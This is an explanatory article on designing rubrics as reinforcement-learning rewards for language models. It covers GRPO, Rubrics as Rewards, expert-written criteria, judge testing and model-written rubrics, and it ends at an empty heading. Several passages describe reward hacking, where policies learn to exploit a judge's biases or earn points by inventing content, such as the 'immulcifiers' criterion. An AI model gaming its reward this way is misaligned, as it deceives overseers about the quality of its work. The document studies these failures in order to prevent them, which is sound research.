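# Rubric design for reinforcement learning: writing, checking and revising the criteria

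## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. To train a language model with a rubric, a second model checks each response against the criteria, and a formula turns the results into a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the first model to increase its reward. The method is meant for tasks that have no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or explaining a scientific idea, where a program cannot compare the response with an answer key.

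Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that uses these numbers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to each prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each response gets a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to make higher-scored responses more likely and lower-scored ones less likely, and repeats this process over thousands of prompts. The policy has no example answer to copy and learns only from which of its own attempts scored better, so any flaw in the scoring affects what it learns.

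Much of the work on rubrics uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

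$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage. Training makes every word of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the changes small, training caps how much any one update can gain by shifting the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a fixed earlier copy.

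GRPO judges each response's reward only against the rewards of the other responses in its group. A reward of 0.5 is good if the others got 0.3 and bad if they got 0.8. If a rubric gives every response the same reward, the version of GRPO that *Range-GRPO* (2026) sets out gives each one an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

### Where the score comes from

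In mathematics and programming, a program can score a response exactly by comparing the final number with the known answer, or by running the code against a set of tests, and returning 1 or 0. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a newsletter overview of the field, Wolfe credits many recent gains in language models to this kind of training, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned score. But this only works when a machine can recognise a correct answer. Two good replies to a patient may differ in wording, order, emphasis and even recommendations, so a string comparison can't distinguish them from bad ones.

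The older alternative is a learned preference score. People look at pairs of responses and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. This works for any subject, but it takes a great many comparisons, and the preference model tends to pick up accidental patterns in the data, such as higher ratings for long or neatly formatted responses. The policy then learns to exploit those patterns. This is called reward hacking, and it means the reward rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exact checks do not extend to open-ended tasks, and that replacing them with a learned score brings reward hacking back.

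Another problem is that nobody can read a preference model to find out what it rewards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) raised this problem about the tens of thousands of human labels behind a typical preference model, and proposed writing the aims down instead. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model then chose the better of two responses to a harmful request according to one of these principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, and used that model to supply the reward.

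The written principles therefore reached the policy only indirectly, through a learned score, and they were the same for every prompt. A principle about avoiding harm is useful when someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, but it does not specify the right dose of a drug. Later work addressed both problems. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that used written safety rules directly as rewards, followed by rubrics written for individual prompts. They treat a constitution and a prompt-specific rubric as the same kind of object, except that the constitution is fixed before anyone has seen the prompt and the rubric is fixed afterwards.

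Prompt-specific rubrics first became common as a way of testing models. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Wolfe thinks the idea of prompt-specific rubrics is hard to credit to any single paper, since instructions to grading models grew more detailed over time. Their first use as training rewards is easier to date.

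### The formula

In July 2025 Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, described a way to train directly on prompt-specific rubrics, which they call RaR. It has three ingredients. A criterion is one statement that a response either meets or fails. A weight is a number that sets how much the criterion counts. The judge is a language model that reads the prompt and the response and decides, for each criterion, whether the response meets it. If a prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is 1 when the response $\hat{y}$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

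$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight available. If all the weights are positive, the reward runs from 0 to 1. The division puts a prompt with seven criteria on the same scale as a prompt with twenty. An exact answer check is the special case where a single criterion has weight 1 and a program judges it.

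A sum like this can provide a training signal where pass-or-fail scoring can't, because GRPO compares the rewards of answers to the same question. If all sixteen answers to a hard question are wrong, an exact check gives each one zero and the policy learns nothing. A rubric can still score an answer whose reasoning is half right above one that made no progress.

Gunjal and colleagues tried a second way of combining the criteria, in which the judge sees the whole rubric at once and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation.

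### What RaR did and found

The experiments covered medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, working from a reference answer (a trusted answer to the prompt). The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the models wrote 7.5 on average. In a separate test, rubrics written by physicians trained a policy about as well as model-written ones.

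Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 300 steps. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged them. For comparison, they also trained the same policy on direct scores. In this setup, the judge saw the prompt and the response but no rubric, and rated the response from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) by its own standard.

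They then tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The best version of RaR, which used implicit aggregation with its single overall rating, beat direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement on a score of 25 gives about 33. The weighted sum also beat the untrained model, but by less. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones.

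The 31% probably overstates the rubric's effect. The rubrics were distilled from reference answers, but the judge in the direct-scoring condition saw no reference answer, so the two conditions differed in information as well as format. When Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the reference answer and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, RaR's lead shrank to what they call "small but consistent gains". That comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of splitting the assessment into criteria.

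The HealthBench result is also weakened because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and graded the final test. A policy that had learned to produce answers this model overrates would look better than it was. The direct-scoring policy was trained with the same grader and could have benefited in the same way, so the comparison is less affected. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because the questions have fixed answers, but the gain there was smaller.

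Researchers still use RaR's datasets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 study of reward hacking, trains its science policies on 18,333 of their prompts.

### Seven criteria for one question

Gunjal and colleagues print one medical rubric in full. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg in the first four hours. He has metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood has become dangerously acidic. His pH is 7.05, against a normal value of about 7.4. His base deficit, a measure of the base needed to bring each litre of blood back to normal, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre.

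The reference answer starts from a standard formula, base deficit times body weight times 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. It then says not to give that much. Doctors usually correct only part of the deficit at first, for safety, and the answer recommends about 150 mEq over the four hours. From this GPT-4o produced seven criteria, here in short form:

| Criterion | A response meets it if it... | Label | Training weight |
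|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate calculation | identifies and applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Safe dosing recommendation | clearly recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Partial correction justification | explains that the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, to avoid complications | Important | 0.7 |
| Step-by-step calculation | shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then notes the lower, adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
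| Patient data accuracy | works the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 into the explanation | Important | 0.7 |
| Base deficit interpretation | says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis requiring caution | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoid overcorrection risk | mentions the risks of correcting too fast with the full dose | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **5.3** |

GPT-4o gave each criterion its own weight, from 5 for the essential ones down to −1 for the pitfall. The weighted-sum version of RaR replaced those weights with one fixed weight per label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

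The table rewords the pitfall criterion because the published text is confusing. A pitfall is a common mistake, and the published criterion for this one is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A response literally meets that criterion by leaving out the warning. This works with the published weight of −1, because the response loses a point for the omission. HealthBench works this way, and the grading instructions reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tell the judge to mark a negative criterion as met only when the response makes the mistake. But the training weight is +0.9, so a judge that read the criterion literally would reward the omission.

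According to a footnote in *Rubrics as Rewards*, pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. The example does not follow that rule, and neither do the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, which required GPT-4o to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The scores below follow the footnote and count the pitfall as met when the response avoids the fault.

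### Two answers

Suppose the policy writes two responses. Both cite the patient's weight and blood values correctly and note that a base deficit of 40 indicates severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment, but they differ after that.

Answer A states the formula, calculates 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, and recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours. It doesn't mention the danger of correcting too fast.

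Answer B recommends 100 mEq of bicarbonate over the first four hours, followed by new blood tests, but shows no formula. It explains that the first dose should correct only part of the deficit, because giving too much too quickly can take the blood from too acidic to too alkaline.

A earns 1.0 for the formula, 0.7 for the patient data and 0.3 for the remark on the base deficit. Its arithmetic is correct, but it fails the step-by-step criterion because that criterion also requires the adjusted dose. B earns 0.7 for justifying a partial correction, 0.7 for the patient data, 0.3 for the base deficit and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall. It gets nothing for the recommendation because its dose is 100 mEq and the criterion requires "about 150".

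$$r_A = \frac{1.0+0.7+0.3}{5.3} = \frac{2.0}{5.3} \approx 0.38 \qquad r_B = \frac{0.7+0.7+0.3+0.9}{5.3} = \frac{2.6}{5.3} \approx 0.49$$

Which response scores higher depends on how the judge reads the pitfall. If the judge took the published wording literally and the weight stayed at +0.9, A would earn the points for not mentioning the subject and its score would rise to 0.55, while B's would drop to 0.32.

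B's dose of 100 mEq is a little under the range on the drug's US label, but close to what doctors give. The suggested dose on the label, Hospira's *SODIUM BICARBONATE*, is 2 to 5 mEq per kilogram over four to eight hours in less urgent cases, or 130 to 325 mEq for this patient. The low end spread over eight hours would put only 65 mEq into the first four. In *Incidence and management of metabolic acidosis with sodium bicarbonate in the ICU*, Fujii, Udy and colleagues (2021) examined records from 18 intensive care units in Australia, Japan and Taiwan. They found a median dose of 110 mEq over the first 24 hours, with the middle half of patients getting between 100 and 208. A's 780 mEq is more than twice the label's upper figure, and according to the label it is "unwise" to attempt full correction even within the first 24 hours.

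The example is meant to show how scoring works, not to guide treatment. The base deficit of 40 in the question looks implausibly high. In three groups of patients listed in *Bicarbonate in diabetic ketoacidosis*, a systematic review, the average base deficit was 22 to 24 and the average pH was between 7.05 and 7.09. It is also unsettled whether bicarbonate helps such patients at all. *Bicarbonate in AKI and acidemia to reduce mortality* (Filev and Saritas, 2025) summarises a French trial in 640 patients with severe acidosis and kidney injury. About 62% died within 90 days whether or not they got bicarbonate, though fewer of those who got it went on to dialysis or similar treatment (35% against 50%).

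A, which recommends a dangerous dose, still scores below B, but only by 0.11. The effect of this gap under GRPO depends on the rest of the group. If A and B were the only two responses, their advantages would be −1 and +1, whatever the size of the gap. But if the judge wrongly denied B the 0.7 for its explanation of partial correction, the order would reverse. If the group also included a third response that met all seven criteria and scored 1.0, the average would rise to 0.62. A's advantage would then be −0.91 and B's −0.49, so training would make both answers less likely, even though B is safe.

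Both answers fail the dosing criterion, A for recommending 780 mEq and B for recommending 100, and each loses 1.0 point. The rubric doesn't distinguish a dose that could harm the patient from one that is 50 mEq below the reference answer. B, the safe answer, leads by 0.6 points out of 5.3 because of its explanation and its warning, and gets no credit for its dose.

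## Writing criteria by hand

The dosing criterion in the bicarbonate rubric came from a single reference answer and rejected both a safe dose and a dangerous one. People who write criteria by hand try to catch faults like this before training starts.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to write criteria by hand. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data to AI developers. Their dataset, ComplexConstraints, has 1,000 prompts for training and 75 for testing, all modelled on everyday professional work. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. In one example from Surge AI, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule that satisfies 18 interlocking constraints, such as each person's days off and a dishwasher on every night shift. In another, a team of six has £3,000 to furnish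 an office, and the rubric has 30 criteria.

### From prompt to finished rubric

An expert in the field writes the prompt and drafts a reference answer. The rubric's author reads several models' responses and restates in their own words what the user wants and why. The author then writes the criteria, using the restatement and the reference answer as guides. A second expert reviews the rubric independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

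Reading model responses before writing the criteria shows the author where models go wrong and how hard the prompt is. GRPO needs prompts on which responses score differently, so Surge AI's authors tried their prompts on a leading model and adjusted them. In June 2026 the best model on the public leaderboard met every criterion on only 40.4% of the test prompts, but partial credit still separates better responses from worse ones.

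Reading the other responses may also keep an author from treating the reference answer as the only good one. An author who had read answer B would have had to decide whether its 100 mEq dose deserved the points.

### What a criterion should ask for

Mehta and colleagues want criteria to follow the user's intent, even when it differs from the literal wording of the request. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on the request alone would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which would not help this user. A policy trained on such rubrics would learn to respond to the wording of a request and ignore its context.

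Surge AI gives another example on its website. A user asks how to get the last three characters of each filename to extract the file extensions. Three characters are too few for ".jpeg" and too many for ".c". A response that splits the name at the final dot is better, but it would fail a criterion that required the last three characters.

Rubric authors who consider the user's intent also write criteria for things the prompt never asks for. For example, a competent restaurant manager won't assign staff who observe religious dietary restrictions to prepare pork, and a criterion can check this even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The author may guess the intent wrongly, and the second expert's review is the main safeguard against this. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often reviewers disagreed with authors about what a user wanted.

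**How much one criterion should cover.** Mehta and colleagues aim for criteria that each cover the smallest *meaningful* unit. They think the usual advice to test one thing per criterion does harm when rubric writers apply it literally. They warn that criteria that are too fine can steer training towards responses that are "confidently wrong in superficially similar ways".

The bicarbonate rubric illustrates the problem. Its step-by-step criterion is a compound criterion, which means it requires more than one thing. The response must show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 and then note the lower, adjusted dose. Suppose an author splits it into four criteria: the response multiplies the base deficit by the weight, multiplies the result by 0.3, reaches 780, and notes a lower dose. If the author labels all four Important, each gets a weight of 0.7, and the total rises from 5.3 to 7.4. Answer A does all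 the arithmetic but then recommends the full 780 mEq, so it earns three of the four. Answer B shows no arithmetic and earns only the last.

$$r_A = \frac{2.0+2.1}{7.4} \approx 0.55 \qquad r_B = \frac{2.6+0.7}{7.4} \approx 0.45$$

The dangerous answer now scores higher because the rubric gives credit three times for the same piece of arithmetic. Splitting the criterion into one for the whole calculation and one for the lower dose would keep B ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. The judge would also no longer have to give one verdict on two questions.

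**Putting the answer in the criterion.** A criterion about a fact should state the fact, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI, gives an example. One of its criteria is whether the response correctly defines the liquidity ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows.

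The danger is that the judge accepts only the answer in the criterion, as happened with "about 150 mEq". An undated guide for rubric authors, *best practices*, calls for an explicit tolerance on calculated numbers, typically 0.5% to 1%. That suits a calculation with one right result. A dose that depends on clinical judgement would need a range wide enough to include what competent doctors give.

Where several answers are acceptable, the criterion can list a few as examples. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ResearchRubrics*, another Scale AI benchmark, on reports written by AI research tools. They told the judge that the examples were correct but not exhaustive. They measured the judge's agreement with humans by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement from 0.733 to 0.760 on reports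 from Google's tool and from 0.709 to 0.721 on reports from OpenAI's.

When a language model expanded each criterion into a sentence of about 100 words, agreement on the Google reports fell from 0.760 to 0.564. The model was told to add any missing information, so the new criteria probably required more than the people who wrote the originals had intended.

**Making the criterion checkable.** A judge should be able to decide from the response and the criterion alone. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to contain all the information needed to grade it, and to be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict. *best practices* recommends verbs such as "states", "identifies" and "calculates" over "analyzes" or "considers". For the bicarbonate question, a judge would have to guess what satisfies "considers the risk of overcorrection", but could check the response directly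 for "states that correcting too fast can make the blood too alkaline".

### Testing a criterion on the judge

Even a carefully worded criterion can mean one thing to its author and another to the judge. Mehta and colleagues test every criterion before using it:

1. The author drafts the criterion and grades a reference answer by hand.
2. The judge grades the same answer. If the verdicts differ, the author looks for an ambiguity in the wording and rewrites it.
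3. The author edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, for example by removing the fact that the criterion requires.
4. The judge grades the edited answer, and the author checks that its verdict has flipped too.

The last two steps, the flip test, catch a problem that the first two can miss. A judge that marks every criterion as met will agree with the author on any good reference answer. The author can detect this only by spoiling the answer and seeing that the verdict stays the same.

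One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge objected to the phrase "his heart". Both words start with the same letter, but the author had meant the poetic device. The revised criterion defined alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, which excludes "his heart" because "his" is normally unstressed. With the new wording, the judge agreed with the author on both versions of the poem.

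The same procedure would have caught the confusing pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric, because the author and a judge that read it literally would have disagreed about answer B. The author could then reword the criterion as "Warns of the risks of correcting too fast", delete the warning from B, and check that the judge's verdict changed from met to failed.

The test covers only one judge and two versions of one answer. During training the policy writes thousands of responses, which shift towards whatever the judge rewards. Mehta and colleagues call their testing a defence against reward hacking. When they compared responses from before and after training, they found no systematic loss of quality. But they didn't train a second model on untested criteria, so it is unclear how much the testing helped.

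### What training on the rubrics achieved

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether each response met the criteria, and the reward was the fraction met. Training raised the share of criteria the model met on the held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about sixty times its size, which had not been trained on the dataset, met 73.9%.

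The held-out prompts come from the same authors as the training prompts, and a language model grades them too. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge could do well on both, as Surge AI points out. The results on two outside benchmarks are therefore more informative:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF (tasks passed) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
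| MultiChallenge (tasks passed) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

MultiChallenge consists of multi-turn conversations, whereas every training prompt was a single message. The largest gain there was in remembering earlier instructions, where the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. In one conversation, the user starts by asking for replies of no more than three sentences, and eight turns later asks for a complete guide to photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in every run, while the trained model kept to three. Surge AI's explanation is that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they come in one message or over a long conversation.

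MultiChallenge is probably a better test than AdvancedIF. Surge AI says it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, although Mehta and colleagues describe that benchmark as independently designed, with different rubric authors.

All these figures come from a single training run, so the gains might be larger or smaller if it were repeated. An earlier workshop version, *Complex-IF and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), also reported a gain of 12.2 points for a model with 235 billion parameters. Neither version isolates the effect of writing the criteria by hand, which would require training the same model on the same prompts with criteria from another source. Surge AI sells expert-written data, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

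### How three benchmarks used experts

HealthBench, PRBench and ResearchRubrics all use hand-written criteria, but their authors had different kinds of expertise.

| | HealthBench | PRBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 262 physicians | 182 legal and finance professionals | People with a strong science or technology background |
| Tasks | 5,000 health conversations | 1,100 legal and financial questions | 101 research prompts |
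| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | 2,593 |
| Criteria per task | about 10 on average | 10 to 30 | 20 to 43 |

PRBench had the most explicit requirements for its experts. The legal experts all had a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Candidates also had to pass a résumé check and a qualification test. The experts wrote questions that they or their clients would actually ask, and the rubrics for those questions. A second expert then reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the writing rules.

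For ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues had one person write the prompt and criteria, a second give feedback until the two agreed, and a third make the final changes. These contributors chose subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them. Sharma and colleagues did not let a model draft any criteria, because they thought a draft might bias reviewers.

HealthBench combines criteria for individual conversations with 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated medical summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 35,028 were specific to one conversation and 6,152 were shared. About 30% described something a response should avoid.

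### How far experts agree

Experts can accept a criterion as fair and still disagree about how to apply it. In PRBench, independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria to be accurate, relevant and well constructed. But when two experts graded responses to 101 tasks, their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Physicians also disagreed often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians graded each response on a given criterion, and the graders were split in 22.5% of cases. The 77.5% agreement rate is closer to chance than it may seem, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases.

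Few of the splits came from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. An author may therefore prevent some splits by adding missing details to the prompt, but this would not prevent most of them, because such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

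These physician verdicts cover only the shared criteria, which are general by design. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared three judge models on HealthBench and found that they agreed far more often on criteria written for a single question than on the shared ones. Physicians might not show the same pattern. The result still favours specific criteria when the aim is consistent grading, but such criteria can catch only the errors their writers anticipated.

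### What it costs

ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt and a little over an hour per criterion, including the time spent writing the prompts. RaR's medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each, or roughly 150,000 criteria. At the same rate, writing them by hand would take about 160,000 hours, which is about 80 years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is rough, since research prompts are long and a short medical rubric might take less time per criterion.

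One way to spend less is to have experts grade a small sample and explain their grades. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard to train a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries by whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained why. The researchers used these explanations to derive four criteria for all queries: keeping the user's meaning, keeping important names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. Before training, they checked the judge's scores against held-back expert grades.

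The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of search quality. After training, the top three search results contained the answer for 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% when the reward used search quality alone. Searching with the user's original question also gave 71.9%, so the whole procedure gained about two percentage points. The test used a public set of general questions, so it doesn't show how well the method works on financial documents.

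The same four criteria could work for every prompt here because good search queries need much the same qualities on any subject. Medical questions vary more, which may be why a fixed list worked less well for RaR.

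## Having a model write the criteria

Writing criteria by hand is too slow for a dataset the size of RaR's. Developers therefore mostly have language models write them, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models. The survey also warns that rubrics below a certain quality do active harm.

A model given only the prompt tends to write generic criteria, so most methods also provide material such as a reference answer, a set of responses, or rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions. Each source introduces its own mistakes into the rubric.

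### Drawing criteria from a reference answer

RaR's procedure is the simplest. The writer model receives the question, the reference answer and about a page of instructions, and returns the whole rubric at once. Each criterion has a short title, a weight, and a one-sentence description that begins with its label. RaR tells the writer model that a non-expert should be able to apply each criterion without looking anything up, so the criteria often contain the answer. It also tells the model that the reference answer is "not necessarily exhaustive" and should serve only as guidance.

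GPT-4o did not follow that last instruction well in the bicarbonate rubric, where it made the suggested dose of about 150 mEq an essential requirement.

Errors in the question can get into the rubric too. One of RaR's science prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and then asks for examples of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. That isn't a word, and is probably a mistake for "emulsifiers", which help oil and water mix. The one-sentence reference answer says that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote seven criteria for this prompt, and one requires the response to explain how immulcifiers change solubility and to give an example.

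That criterion is labelled Important, so in training it is worth 0.7 points out of 5.3. A response that makes up chemistry about immulcifiers can earn those points, while one that says it doesn't recognise the term probably can't. If the two are otherwise equal, the made-up answer scores 0.13 higher (0.7/5.3), and GRPO makes it more likely.

Only one of the seven criteria, about which solvent works better, comes from the reference answer. The rest come from the wording of the question or from o3-mini's own knowledge of chemistry. Surge AI's rubric writers restate what the user wants in their own words before they write any criteria, and a writer who did that would have had trouble with "immulcifiers" straight away.

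### Contrasting better and worse responses

Many prompts have no reference answer, but a model can also write criteria by comparing responses whose ranking is already known. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) used this method to build a dataset of about 35,700 prompts. The writer model gets a prompt and two or more responses in order of preference. It returns "hard rules", which are requirements stated in the prompt, and "principles", which are more general qualities that explain the ranking.

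In one example, the prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The better response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the worse one is "I did not hear from you". Both are negative sentences, so the hard rule of using the negative form barely separates them. The principles separate them better because they require the response to keep the original meaning and structure.

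The same model then uses the rubric to compare the responses again, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong winner.

Suppose a writer model saw the two bicarbonate answers, with B (100 mEq) marked as better than A (780 mEq). It might write the criterion "Recommends giving only part of the calculated deficit in the first four hours", which B meets and A fails. If this replaced the criterion that requires about 150 mEq, at the same weight of 1.0, the scores would be

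$$r_A = \frac{2.0}{5.3} \approx 0.38 \qquad r_B = \frac{2.6+1.0}{5.3} \approx 0.68$$

B's lead would grow from 0.11 to 0.30. The writer might instead notice that A shows its arithmetic and B doesn't, and write "Keeps calculations out of the answer". That criterion is useless, but it also favours B, so it would pass the filter. The filter can only check whether a rubric reproduces the known ranking of the responses it was based on, not whether it does so for a good reason.

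The known ranking may also be unreliable. For the medical and science prompts, Liu and colleagues generated responses with small open models and ranked them with two learned preference models. Rubrics were meant to replace scores like these, and any bias in the scores, such as a bias toward long answers, can end up in the criteria.

Liu and colleagues then used the dataset to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to compare responses using that rubric. On benchmarks that test whether a judge can pick the better response, the pair averaged 70.1, compared with 57.7 for a single Qwen3-8B that did both jobs without this training.

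*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the model from basing criteria on accidental differences between responses. A model first examines each response separately and supports each remark with a quotation from the instructions and another from the response. If the instructions say "no python code", for instance, the model has to point to the Python code in the response. A larger model then compares the two sets of remarks and writes a short rubric that explains the difference.

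They used 3,000 of these examples to train an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer. With its rubrics, an off-the-shelf judge of the same size averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, about the same as a judge fully trained for the task (85.2%). However, the writer reads the two responses to be compared, so each rubric is made for one pair. GRPO needs a rubric that works for every response in the group.

### Contrasting responses that are all very good

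Comparing a good answer with a bad one tends to produce criteria that any decent answer meets. Once the policy writes decent answers, they all get the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that rubric writers should focus on the differences between the best responses.

Their argument is mathematical. Suppose training maximises a reward $r$ and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point $\pi_0$. The ideal result is a model $\pi$ with

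$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor for a response with a reward of 1.0 is $e^{5}$, or about 148, times the factor for a response with a reward of 0.5. The trained model therefore writes mostly the kind of response that the rubric scores highest.

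To see what happens when the rubric is wrong, let $u$ be the rubric's score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of responses with that score. The average true quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

This is an average of $q(u)$ in which the highest scores count most. Zhang and colleagues calculated the outcome for several kinds of reward error. A reward that ranked the top 10% of responses correctly and misgraded the rest did almost as well as a perfect one after a moderate amount of training. A reward that reversed the order of the top responses looked acceptable early on, but true quality collapsed as training continued. The model is simplified: it assumes that equally good responses always get the same score, which isn't true of real rubrics.

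The method they built on this idea has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Several strong models write a pool of 16 responses.
3. A judge scores the pool with the current rubric and picks out the two highest-scoring responses.
4. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between these two and adds or rewrites criteria to separate them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied under the first rubric. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response must mention the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the answers met it.

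Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 5,000 medical prompts with rubrics from different stages of this process. They compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model, and also tested it on HealthBench:

| Rubric used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8% | 0.172 |
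| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Better rubrics also delayed reward hacking. With the first rubric, the win rate began to fall after about 60 training steps, even though the reward was still rising. With the most refined rubrics, this happened only after about 160 steps.

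GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged each comparison, so a policy that learned GPT-4.1's preferences would have a high win rate whether or not its answers were better. The HealthBench results are more convincing because physicians wrote those criteria. GPT-4.1 also had to judge which of two strong responses was better without any outside information.

Even the refined rubrics were poor at telling good responses apart. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and checked how often the one that GPT-4.1 preferred also scored higher under each rubric. With ties counted as failures, this happened for 47.9% of pairs under the most refined rubrics, up from 40.3% under the first version.

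### Pooling several roles or drafts

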